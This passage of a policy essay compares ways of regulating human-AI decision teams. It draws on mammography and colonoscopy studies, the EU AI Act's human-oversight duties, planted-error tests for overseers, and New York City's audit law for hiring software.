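The software's performance in practice didn't match what its approval suggested, and this mismatch didn't require any company to cheat. That is a warning for any regulator that plans to rely on a test before release. But the history is only an analogy for a complementarity mandate, because the first approval came 14 years before the FDA issued its guidance on reader studies, and radiologists using the software never had to outperform both unaided radiologists and the software alone.

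### The MASAI trial

Modern AI has done much better in screening. The strongest evidence is MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial that enrolled 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022. In the standard arm, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other arm, a program scored each mammogram's risk. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, one radiologist then read the low- and intermediate-risk mammograms and two read the high-risk ones, all with the program's marks to help them. About 90% of the examinations in this arm went to a single reader.

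In January 2026, Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues published the trial's final results, on interval cancers, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. Interval cancers are those that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screen. An earlier analysis had covered detection and workload.

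| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. The interval cancers are an important check, because a program could raise detection by finding slow tumours that would never have done harm, while missing as many dangerous ones as before. The researchers wanted to rule out a 20% rise in interval cancers, and they did. Their best estimate was a 12% fall, with a range from a 35% fall to an 18% rise, so they can't say that interval cancers became rarer. Sánchez points out that the trial didn't measure either deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis (the detection of cancers that would never have caused trouble).

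So the Swedish team beat a strong human baseline with much less human work. The number of readers in the baseline matters a great deal. In a Danish screening population, *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* reports a sensitivity of 63.7% for the first reader and 73.9% for two readers with arbitration, with almost the same specificity. A mandate would therefore be far easier to satisfy if it let a firm compare its team with one radiologist instead of two.

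MASAI doesn't show complementarity, because it had no arm in which the program decided alone. The radiologists and the program together caught 80.5% of the cancers. If the program alone would have caught 78% at the same specificity, the team was complementary. If it would have caught 83%, the radiologists' involvement led to some missed cancers. The trial's published results would be the same in either case. Including an AI-only arm can change the conclusion. In a trial of written diagnostic cases that Sánchez also reviews, physicians scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

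Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, came closer. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and the researchers then compared different combinations of readers on the same women. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, compared with two radiologists, one radiologist plus the AI found 4% more cancers and the AI alone found 2% fewer. That suggests the radiologist added something, but these figures leave out false alarms. A conference of radiologists also reviewed the examinations that the AI flagged, so the "AI alone" result still involved radiologists.

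Under a complementarity mandate, a health service couldn't adopt the MASAI arrangement based on the MASAI trial alone. It would first need a separate test of the program working without radiologists. That test could use stored mammograms and follow-up records, so it needn't put anyone at risk, but it would delay a system that had already found more cancers with fewer staff. In return, the health service would learn whether its radiologists' remaining work was improving the result.

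The gains with modern AI have also appeared in routine screening, unlike those with the older software. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that radiologists in a German study of 463,094 women found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without, while calling back about the same share of women. In Denmark's programme, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 and false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. These comparisons weren't randomised, but together with MASAI they make it hard to argue that good results with human-AI teams always fade outside the laboratory.

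### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

A human-AI team can improve even as the person's own skill declines. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for and removes adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancer. AI programs can highlight possible adenomas on the live video. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one.

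*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a program at the end of 2021. The centres were taking part in a trial that switched the AI on or off according to the date, so the same doctors still did some colonoscopies without it. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done in the three months after.

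| | Colonoscopies | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by six percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The difference remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex. The researchers suspect that doctors who are used to prompts become less motivated and focused without them.

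There are good reasons to doubt that the clinicians lost skill, and the researchers raise several of them. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of procedures in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, so the patients and the pace of work may have changed. The two centres with the highest detection rates beforehand had the largest falls, as would happen if their earlier rates had been partly luck. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy didn't change, and these matter more for cancer. Three months is also a short time for clinicians with an average of 27 years' experience to lose a skill. They may instead have paid less attention on days without the AI, which would be easier to reverse.

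A Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues found no such decline. According to the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), the study followed more than 4,700 matched colonoscopies over three years at a single centre. Doctors who had started with a detection rate of at least 25% got better even without the AI, and the others neither improved nor got worse. The follow-up was much longer than in the Polish study, but some of the researchers had developed the software, and nobody knows whether the result holds at other centres.

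The two studies don't settle how large the risk is, or even whether it exists. Doctors' skill may depend on how a hospital introduces the program, for instance on whether they treat the prompts as lessons or as a substitute for looking. The Polish result is still more worrying for a regulator, because a test of doctors working with the program could easily miss it.

### How lost skill lowers the bar

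If the Polish centres had tested their doctors in early 2022, the AI would have looked helpful, because the detection rate was 25.3% with it and 22.4% without it. It would have looked useless or worse next to the 28.4% that the same doctors had achieved a few months earlier, although the difference between 25.3% and 28.4% could be chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the same effect may have inflated the benefit of AI in earlier randomised trials, if the doctors in the unaided arm were already used to it.

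In a complementarity test, the effect of a doctor losing skill depends on whether the doctor or the program is better. Suppose that in 1,000 cases the doctor alone makes 80 errors, the program makes 100, and the team makes 85. The team fails because it makes more errors than the doctor alone. A few years later, the doctor has lost some skill and makes 95 errors alone, while the team makes 90. Patients now suffer five more errors than before, but the team passes because the number to beat has risen from 80 to 95, without anyone manipulating the baseline.

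The program's error count limits how far a doctor's lost skill can lower the standard. Once the doctor makes more than 100 errors, the program is the more accurate of the two, and the number to beat stays at 100 however much more skill the doctor loses. From then on, lost skill makes the test harder to pass, because the doctor catches fewer of the program's mistakes. The FDA's comparison has no such limit. If the doctor's errors rose to 150, a team that made 140 would still count as an improvement. On this point, a complementarity mandate would protect patients better than existing practice does.

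A regulator could test the program with doctors who have never used AI, but if nearly every hospital has it, such doctors will be hard to find and mostly new to the job. It could keep the scores from before the program arrived, but they would slowly go out of date. Or it could require hospitals to switch the AI off on randomly chosen days, as the Polish trial did, and check whether doctors' unaided performance falls. That would reveal a decline early, but if the AI helps, patients seen on those days would get worse care.

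## The EU AI Act: a duty of effective oversight without a score

The EU's AI Act requires people to oversee "high-risk" AI systems, which include many used in hiring, credit scoring, education, public administration and medicine. It sets no level of performance that the people and the system must reach together. Firms could defeat a complementarity mandate by gaming its required score. The Act has no score to game, but it could still fail because, without one, almost any arrangement might count as oversight.

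### What an overseer must be able to do

The Act divides the work between a system's provider, which develops it and puts it on the market, and its deployer, which uses it. For the scan-reading program, the vendor is the provider and the clinic is the deployer. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use. According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the design must enable overseers to:

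- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it well enough to notice malfunctions and unexpected results
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the system's output correctly
- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it safely to a halt.

The provider can build the necessary measures into the software, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. Article 14 sets no test or threshold for any of the five abilities. For example, an overseer has to remain aware of automation bias, but the article doesn't limit how many of the program's mistakes that person may accept. Its only numerical requirement applies to systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. At least two competent people must separately confirm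 a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the duties the clinic would have as a deployer. It would have to follow the vendor's instructions, monitor the program, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the clinic had reason to think the program was dangerous even when staff followed the instructions, it would have to stop using the program and inform the vendor and the authorities. It would also have to keep the program's automatic logs for at least six months. The clinic could largely decide for itself how to organise its staff.

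These are management-based duties in Coglianese and Lazer's sense. Their purpose is broader than accuracy, because oversight under Article 14 is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Someone who shuts down a malfunctioning program once a year may prevent serious harm while barely changing the average error rate, so a complementarity score could leave out most of that person's value.

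### Accuracy, documentation and monitoring

The Act also sets no accuracy figure. Article 15, as adopted in 2024, requires "an appropriate level of accuracy", and providers have to justify their own figures in a technical file. According to the European Commission's *Annex IV* page, the file must include test reports, the system's expected accuracy overall and for particular groups of people, an explanation of why the chosen metrics suit the system, and an assessment of the oversight measures the system needs.

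So the vendor has to report how accurate its program is, but not how accurate doctors are when they use it. The FDA's reader studies, by contrast, test doctors with and without a program.

Ferrario and colleagues present the Act as an example of duties that continue after approval, citing Article 3(20) and Annex IV. Annex IV is relevant because it requires the technical file to describe the provider's monitoring system and plan. But Article 3(20) defines conformity assessment, the process of showing that a system meets the Act's requirements. Article 3(25) defines a monitoring system, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX* page indicates, and Article 72 requires providers to have one. The citation error doesn't affect their argument, because the duty exists.

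Under Article 72, a provider must actively and systematically collect and analyse data on its system's performance for as long as the system is in use. The European Commission's *Article 72* page adds that the data must allow the provider to check whether the system still meets the Act's design requirements. Those include human oversight under Article 14, so tracking only the software's accuracy would not be enough. But Article 72 doesn't specify what data would show that oversight still works. Lawmakers originally told the Commission to adopt a binding template for monitoring plans by February 2026. The amended article calls only for guidance, including a template, by 2 September 2027.

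### A later start and unfinished standards

No company has to comply with Articles 14 and 26 yet. For uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring, they were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law adopted in July 2026 moved the date to 2 December 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, the law firm Steptoe gives the new date as 2 August 2028. There is therefore no record yet of how the oversight duties work in practice.

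The amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), cites delays in preparing technical standards as one reason for the changes. It also lets the Commission limit some of the Act's requirements for certain products where other EU law protects people equally well. Oversight of medical programs could therefore depend partly on medical-device law.

The missing standards could give firms a way to check whether a system is "effectively overseen". The relevant draft, prEN 18229-1, covers logging, transparency and human oversight. It was still in development in December 2025, according to a non-binding guide from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025). Without a harmonised standard to apply, a provider must describe its own solution in the technical file.

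### What "effective" could mean

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, suggests demanding working definitions in its *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025). Oversight is "meaningful" when a person's active involvement improves the quality of the system's decisions, and "effective" when it has a tangible positive impact on outcomes. The EDPS does not present these as an interpretation of the law. Both definitions compare a human-AI team with the system alone, which is half of the test for complementarity. *TechDispatch #2/2025* also warns against assuming that people and machines together do better than either alone.

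Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe three increasingly demanding ways for oversight to reduce harm. In a handover, a person takes control when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. In error detection, the person also identifies bad outputs and decides whether to override them. In synergy, the person corrects the system's mistakes and leaves its right answers alone, up to the point where the two together perform better than either alone.

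Complementarity is therefore the highest level on this scale, and the five abilities in Article 14 mostly concern the two lower levels. A safety driver who can reliably stop a car before a crash provides useful oversight even if the software drives better on every ordinary trip. A mandate would require complementarity everywhere, while the Act doesn't clearly specify how far up the scale a deployer must get.

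A complementarity test might measure the wrong person. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) distinguish people whose input a decision needs from people who can correct a process that would otherwise run without them, and count only the second role as oversight. A radiologist who must sign every report has the first role, while a safety officer who reviews the program's results each month and can suspend it has the second. One person can hold both roles, but must then judge a process they are part of. The clinic's team score would reflect the radiologist's work, but not whether anyone is watching for a slow decline in the program.

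### How oversight becomes a formality

Baum and Laux point out that a person who clicks "approve" on every output isn't overseeing the process, even if the process can't proceed without them. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) compares vague assurances about a "human in the loop" to greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate how environmentally friendly they are. Firms can also have a legal motive to add a person to the process. Some rights under EU data-protection law apply only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so adding a person can remove a firm's obligations even if that person changes nothing.

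The EDPS describes how Polish employment offices used an algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort jobseekers into three categories, which determined how much support each received. Advisers had the authority to change the category, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to intervene, and some local managers discouraged or banned changes. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, officials were formally responsible for checking automated debt notices to welfare recipients, but many sent them without a proper review, partly because internal targets rewarded the number of notices rather than their accuracy.

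Article 26 could rule out some of this, since an adviser whose manager forbids changes lacks the necessary authority, but an inspector would have to find out about the ban. The privacy professionals' association IAPP notes that companies often treat an organisational chart as sufficient proof of oversight. Bauer (2026), who runs a compliance firm, argues in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* that regulators can observe procedures, such as who has the job and what training they had, but that these are a poor guide to whether the person can catch a mistake.

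Qualified people with real authority can also fail. Bauer cites a study in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans. The researchers attributed 45.5% of the errors clinicians made with AI assistance to automation bias.

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, ran a larger experiment on discrimination. According to the EDPS, 1,400 professionals took part in experiments on hiring and lending. Some saw recommendations from an AI system, either one designed to reduce bias or one that wasn't, and others saw none. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests before fairness. Teaching such staff about automation bias would address only part of the problem, because noticing an unfair recommendation doesn't help much if they think their employer would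 prefer it.

### The case for measuring oversight

Ben Green, who carried out the survey of 41 oversight policies, proposes that before a government agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the agency's case. Without such evidence, he argues, an oversight policy lets agencies adopt a flawed algorithm and blame its mistakes on whoever was supposed to catch them.

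While EU lawmakers were still negotiating the Act, *Human Oversight Done Right* (Walter, 2023) proposed compulsory tests of oversight for every high-risk use. The tests would show whether people can tell good advice from bad and overrule the bad. The simplest tests would compare the results under oversight with what would have happened if nobody had intervened. An article in *The Parliament Magazine* proposes a stricter version, with randomised controlled trials as part of the official assessment of high-risk systems. It would also keep a system out of use in its current form if it has biases that oversight can't prevent.

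Walter's case rests on evidence that apparently sensible measures can fail. In an online experiment by Walter and two co-authors, participants received advice from a biased algorithm. A simple explanation of how it worked helped more of them spot the bias but didn't improve their decisions on average, whereas feedback on their past decisions did. The version that didn't help would therefore have passed a checklist requiring that overseers receive an explanation.

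Overruling a system can also do harm. Walter cites a study of US judges who had algorithmic risk scores. If they had followed the scores, they would have jailed far fewer people with no loss to public safety. But Walter doesn't want to abandon oversight, because other research found that staff caught many of an algorithm's mistakes in real cases. Since the results depend on the setting, oversight should be tested in each one.

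Suppose a company tests a hiring tool. It could randomly assign some applications to the tool alone and others to the tool plus a recruiter who can overrule it, then compare the shortlists. But the company wouldn't learn how the rejected applicants would have done in the job. It could use invented applications with known qualifications, though that would make the test less realistic. It would also be wrong to leave real applicants to an unsupervised tool that might discriminate.

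Where the right answer does become known later, as with many scans, the clinic could make an easier comparison. AESIA recommends that systems record both their proposed output and the person's final decision. The clinic could then count the program's errors and the errors in the final decisions for the same patients, while keeping human oversight for everyone.

### How these tests differ from a complementarity mandate

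Walter's simplest comparison leaves out the person working alone, so its results differ from those of a complementarity test. Systems A and B below are the ones compared earlier, and C is the clinic whose doctor outperformed both the program and the team. The numbers are errors per 1,000 cases.

| | Doctor alone | AI alone | Team | Does oversight reduce errors? | Complementarity? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
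| System A | 200 | 180 | 150 | yes | yes |
| System B | 200 | 40 | 50 | no | no |
| System C | 120 | 130 | 125 | yes | no |

System C passes Walter's comparison because the doctor removes five of the program's errors, even though patients would do better with the doctor alone. Green's first requirement, that an agency justify using an algorithm at all, would expose that problem.

The two approaches start from the same facts about system B but lead to different decisions. A complementarity mandate would ban the program. Walter's policy brief recommends that the law limit or prohibit reliance on human oversight when people don't prevent harm or make it worse. Regulators could then consider letting the program decide alone, with 40 errors, or look for another safeguard. The stricter version in The Parliament Magazine would keep a system out of use if it has biases that people can't correct,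 but not merely because the doctors add ten errors to an accurate program.

The Act has no such mechanism. It requires oversight of high-risk systems even when overseers make the decisions worse, although one could argue that oversight which adds errors isn't "effective". A person who slightly lowers accuracy may still be worth keeping, for example to stop the program when it fails badly.

Requiring evidence doesn't remove the incentive to manipulate it. A vendor could more easily show that oversight prevents errors by supplying a program that makes many of them, just as it could lower the baseline under a complementarity mandate. Green's proposal is less vulnerable to this because a reviewer could reject a poor program no matter how many of its mistakes people catch. The reviewers would also have a harder job, because they would have to weigh different kinds of evidence without a formula.

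### Checklists and empirical tests

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, expect enforcement of Article 14 to fall somewhere between checklists and experiments. The two extremes look roughly like this:

| | Checklist | Empirical test |
|---|---|---|
| Records | whether overseers have had training, know about automation bias and have a stop button | how often overseers notice bad outputs, step in when necessary and correct them |
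| Costs | little, because an auditor can mostly check documents and equipment | a lot, because specialists in psychology or human-computer interaction must design, run and interpret studies |
| Misses | whether overseers catch mistakes in practice | harms with no agreed right answer, and changes in staff, software or setting after the test |

Nobody can write a complete checklist for human oversight, because a regulator can always add another item, such as how long a shift may last or what skills an overseer needs. Yet without concrete standards, Langer and colleagues warn, "virtually any implementation could be considered compliant". A company may be able to give an auditor a plausible reason for whatever it did. Vague rules can also hurt careful firms, especially small ones with no compliance department, which may avoid useful systems because they can't tell whether using them would break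 the law.

Experiments answer the more important question, but they have limits. Fairness has several definitions that can't all hold at once, so researchers have to choose one before testing whether overseers catch unfair outputs. A result from a bank's lending team may not apply to a hospital, or even to the same team after its AI system is updated. Reliable advice, such as which explanations help overseers, may take many studies and a meta-analysis.

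Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists with experiments, for instance by running an experiment when a checklist gives unclear results. That trigger seems too weak, because the Polish employment offices could have given clear answers about who was in charge and who had authority to change a category. Token oversight is most dangerous when the paperwork looks good, so it would be better to select some deployers for testing at random and others because their systems can do serious harm.

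Baum and Laux point out that there is no objective standard for "safe enough", a problem that neither method solves. An experiment can show that overseers catch 70% of a program's mistakes, but someone still has to decide whether 70% is acceptable for screening job applications or for setting insulin doses.

### Planted mistakes

A cheaper test is to give overseers outputs that the tester knows are wrong. In its guide, AESIA recommends a "forced error" mode for this. The provider builds it into the software, and the deployer switches it on before release or during training, in an environment that resembles real work. In the guide's example, a system that manages insulin pumps proposes an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values. The doctor has to notice the error, mark the proposal as wrong and give the correct dose. AESIA would let companies use the mode only in test environments,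 because a planted mistake in real work could harm someone.

The test has to include right answers too, or an overseer could get a perfect score by rejecting everything. Suppose a radiologist reviews 500 outputs, including 50 planted mistakes, corrects 40 of the mistakes and wrongly changes nine of the 450 right answers. That is a correction rate of 80% and a false-override rate of 2%. Whether such a person improves on the program depends on how often the program is wrong:

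e × d > (1 − e) × f

Here e is the program's error rate, d is the share of its errors that the overseer corrects, and f is the share of its right answers that the overseer spoils. If the program made 40 errors in 1,000 cases, the radiologist would correct 32 and introduce about 19, leaving 27. If it made only ten, the radiologist would correct eight but introduce about 20, leaving 22. The break-even point is about 24 errors in 1,000. A regulator could make this estimate by combining the test results with the accuracy figures in the provider's technical file, as long as people behave in the test as they do at work.

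Planted mistakes are particularly useful for exposing token oversight. If 50 are planted, a radiologist who corrects 80% of mistakes on average will typically correct between 37 and 43, which is too imprecise to rank two good clinics. But a radiologist who approves everything will correct none. This partly answers Bauer's complaint that regulators can observe only procedures.

A vendor also couldn't pass by weakening its program. The tester chooses the mistakes and the score doesn't depend on a baseline, so, unlike under a complementarity mandate, a better program doesn't make the test harder to pass.

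A vendor that chooses the mistakes can still game the test by planting obvious ones, and staff who see the same set repeatedly can memorise it. An independent body could write the test cases and keep replacing them, but it can only plant the kinds of failure that somebody has thought of. In the example above, one output in ten is wrong, which would keep staff alert. Staff who see a real mistake once a month may pay much less attention. The FDA recognises the same weakness in reader studies with many diseased patients.

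Airports have dealt with the attention problem by planting the tests in ordinary work. Baggage-scanning software can insert pictures of weapons into X-rays of real bags, and tells the screener immediately afterwards that the threat wasn't real. A clinic could do the same if the software revealed each planted mistake before anyone acted on the report. That would go beyond AESIA's advice. It would also suit some uses better than others, because a planted mistake that wasn't removed could hurt a patient.

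Discrimination is harder to plant because one rejected job application may look reasonable, and the pattern may appear only across hundreds. A tester could lower one group's scores throughout a batch and see whether anyone notices, but this would test the person who reviews overall results, not the recruiter who handles single cases. Even then, the Joint Research Centre's experiment suggests that some staff would go along with a biased recommendation that seemed to serve the company. A test in which everyone knows the aim is to find mistakes can't show how people behave when their manager rewards speed.

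If the law set a pass mark, such as correcting 80% of planted mistakes, firms would train their staff to catch the planted kind. A softer rule would require deployers to run the tests, report both rates and investigate when they got worse. Regulators would decide what was safe enough, and could compare similar deployers and inspect those with the worst results. Firms would have less reason to manipulate their results because these wouldn't decide whether they could use the system, though a bad result could still lead to an inspection.

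This seems a better first step than either a complementarity mandate or a checklist alone, but it is untested as regulation. AESIA's examples are invented for teaching, and the guide contains no evidence that forced errors make overseers more careful in real work. The Commission could begin collecting such evidence by including the two rates in its monitoring template, which is due three months before the first oversight duties apply.

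## New York City's audit law for hiring software: one required ratio

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021 and enforced since July 2023, regulates hiring software through a single calculated figure. Unlike the EU's AI Act, it requires a number, though it sets no required value. The number measures bias, not accuracy, so the law is only an analogy for a complementarity mandate. But it has been in force for more than three years, long enough for outsiders to examine how employers responded.

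### The impact ratio

An employer or employment agency may not use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen applicants, or staff up for promotion, unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The main result of the test is the impact ratio. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, defines it in DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023):

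impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for jobs, and a program picks 300 of the men and 240 of the women for interviews. The selection rates are 30% and 24%, so the women's impact ratio is 0.24 / 0.30 = 0.8. The men's is 1 because their selection rate is the highest.

When a program scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, object that employers set their own cut-offs, which are often far from the median. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 520 of the men and 480 of the women score above the median. If the company interviews only the 200 highest scorers, and 130 of them are men, the ratio of women's to men's interview rates is 0.54, but the required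 calculation gives 0.92.

The auditor calculates ratios for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. In one of DCWP's invented examples, a program screens 2,571 applicants and only one ratio falls below 0.8, the one for Native American or Alaska Native women. The program selected seven of the 17 women in this group. Selecting one more would have raised their ratio from 0.79 to about 0.90. The auditor could also leave this ratio out, because the rule allows that for any group under 2% of the data. The employer would still have to publish the group's size and selection rate, so readers could calculate the ratio themselves.

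The auditor can't have helped develop, sell or use the tool, and can't have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. The employer must post a summary of the audit results in the jobs section of its website and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. In another of DCWP's examples, a program that scores applicants for "culture fit" has a ratio of 0.33 for Asian women, and the law would let the employer keep using it.

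Under the "four-fifths rule", US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring method disadvantages a group. This rule of thumb doesn't settle whether anyone broke the law. But an employer that complies with the city's law by posting a ratio of 0.7 has published evidence that a rejected applicant's lawyer could use.

### What the ratio leaves out

None of the required calculations measures validity, meaning whether the tool picks people who can do the job. With enough applicants, a program that chose at random would have a ratio close to 1.

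The ratio is also relative, a weakness it shares with complementarity. If a program selects 30% of men and 18% of women, the women's ratio is 0.6. The vendor can raise it to 0.8 by cutting the men's rate to 22.5%, without selecting any more women.

The audit can also leave out the final human decision. Suppose a recruiter interviews the 300 men and 240 women from the first example and hires 30 of the men and 12 of the women. From application to hiring, the women's ratio is 0.4, but an audit of the screening program would report 0.8. Auditors partly choose how much of the process to examine. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the city's rules let auditors decide what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

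*Applied and Filtered* (2026), a study of Barcelona's public employment agency, suggests how many disparities an overall figure can miss. Women made up 51.5% of the people registered with the agency and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. If everyone else was a man, the impact ratio was about 0.93. When the researchers followed applicants through each stage, they found five disparities, which they attribute to interactions between vacancies, staff's keyword searches, the platform's filters, manual shortlisting and employers' choices. They argue that a New York-style audit would have missed these disparities. The comparison is loose because New York's audits examine whom a tool selects, not who gets hired, but a narrower audit would be unlikely to find more.

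Local Law 144 does not require a human baseline either. A program with a ratio of 0.8 might replace recruiters whose ratio was 0.6, or 0.95, and applicants cannot find out which.

A complementarity mandate would mostly avoid these gaps, because it would require comparing the accuracy of final decisions with a human baseline. But measuring accuracy requires knowing which decisions were right, and employers rarely know that for the people they reject. The impact ratio needs only a count of who applied and who got through, so the city could require it of almost any employer.

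### Who decides whether the law applies

Local Law 144 covers a tool only if the employer uses it to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". Under DCWP's rule, an employer does this in any of three situations:

- it relies on the program's output alone
- it gives that output more weight than any other single criterion
- it uses the output to overrule a conclusion reached in another way, such as a recruiter's.

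A company might choose whom to interview by giving a program's score 40% of the weight, and work experience and a recruiter's rating 30% each. It would need an audit because the score is the heaviest criterion. But the company could describe the same process as 40% for the score and 60% for "the recruiter's overall judgment", which includes experience. On a plain reading of the rule, the score would then no longer be the heaviest criterion and the company would not need an audit, even though the same applicants would get interviews.

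The employer makes this assessment itself. A recruiter who approves whatever the program ranks highest provides only token oversight, but the company can still list that recruiter's judgment as its main criterion. An inspector would have to watch recruiters at work to disprove that. Wright and colleagues (2024) observe in *Null Compliance* that an audit may protect an applicant at one company but not at another that uses the same program.

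Wright and colleagues would base the law's coverage on a system's purpose. The law would then apply to any program that uses applicants' data to score or rank them, regardless of how much weight the employer says it gives the result.

A complementarity mandate could easily have the same loophole. If it applied only where software substantially influenced a decision, a clinic could avoid it by saying that its radiologists treat the program as background information. Wright and colleagues' fix would bring the clinic back under the law, but the regulator would still depend on the clinic's account of how its doctors use the program.

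### What researchers found on employers' websites

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students search for audits the way a job applicant might. The students covered 391 employers and spent up to 30 minutes on each.

| | Employers | Posted an audit | Posted a notice to candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Had none at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
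| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use such software, some may have decided that the law doesn't cover theirs, and some may have paid for an audit and kept it private. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that nobody outside the company can tell whether a missing audit is a violation. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' follow-up emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. The sample consisted largely of employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it is weak evidence about employers such as warehouses or restaurants. It also dates from the law's first months.

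Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8. Wright and colleagues suspect that employers were withholding worse ones. In interviews for a companion study, auditors said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer in an earlier collection took down a report that contained ratios below 0.8, though it may have stopped using the tool.

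An employer would have a motive to risk the city's fine because, as Wright and colleagues note, a discrimination case can cost much more. The fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 for one violation that lasts all year.

Gerchick and colleagues later found a larger set of 116 audits, published up to November 2024, and 53% of them contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This doesn't contradict the earlier finding, because an audit can contain dozens of ratios and a few low ones can be spread over many audits. But many organisations were evidently willing to publish an unfavourable ratio.

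In New York, the risk that employers avoid being measured is more obvious than the risk that they chase the measure, which is the concern of Goodhart's law. A complementarity mandate would give them a stronger reason to avoid measurement, because after a bad result they would lose the use of the software as well as being embarrassed.

### Weak enforcement

The New York State Comptroller audited DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), DCWP had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. They also made test complaints about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% of the calls never reached DCWP.

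Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the hotline referred one test caller to the employer the complaint was about. They write for DCI Consulting, which sells these bias audits and so benefits when employers fear enforcement, but their account largely matches DLA Piper's.

The 32 companies came from lists of employers with published audits, compiled by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union, so the review could not include a company that had posted nothing. This gave employers who were unsure whether the law applied to them another reason not to publish an audit.

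DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. The lack of evidence is a weak defense because a missing audit is hard to interpret. The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools. It declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about.

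Enforcement may now be getting stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert from November, reports that DCWP has more money and staff, a new research and analytics division, and a new commissioner, Samuel Levine, formerly a senior enforcement official at the Federal Trade Commission. The firm advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported that Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. These reported changes are to the department, not to the text of Local Law 144, so an employer can presumably still decide for itself that its recruiters have the final say.

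A complementarity mandate would be harder to enforce than this law. DCWP missed most of the potential problems in reports that consist mainly of counting and division. To check a complementarity result, it would also have to examine how the firm ran the test.

New York relied on complaints from applicants, who seldom know which software has rejected them. The FDA, by contrast, requires a company to submit evidence before it can sell a device. Gerchick and colleagues recommend something similar for hiring, with employers registering an audit with the regulator before they use a tool. A complementarity mandate could include the same requirement. Regulators could then easily spot a missing test, but a bad test would still be hard to detect.

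### The case for a simple public figure

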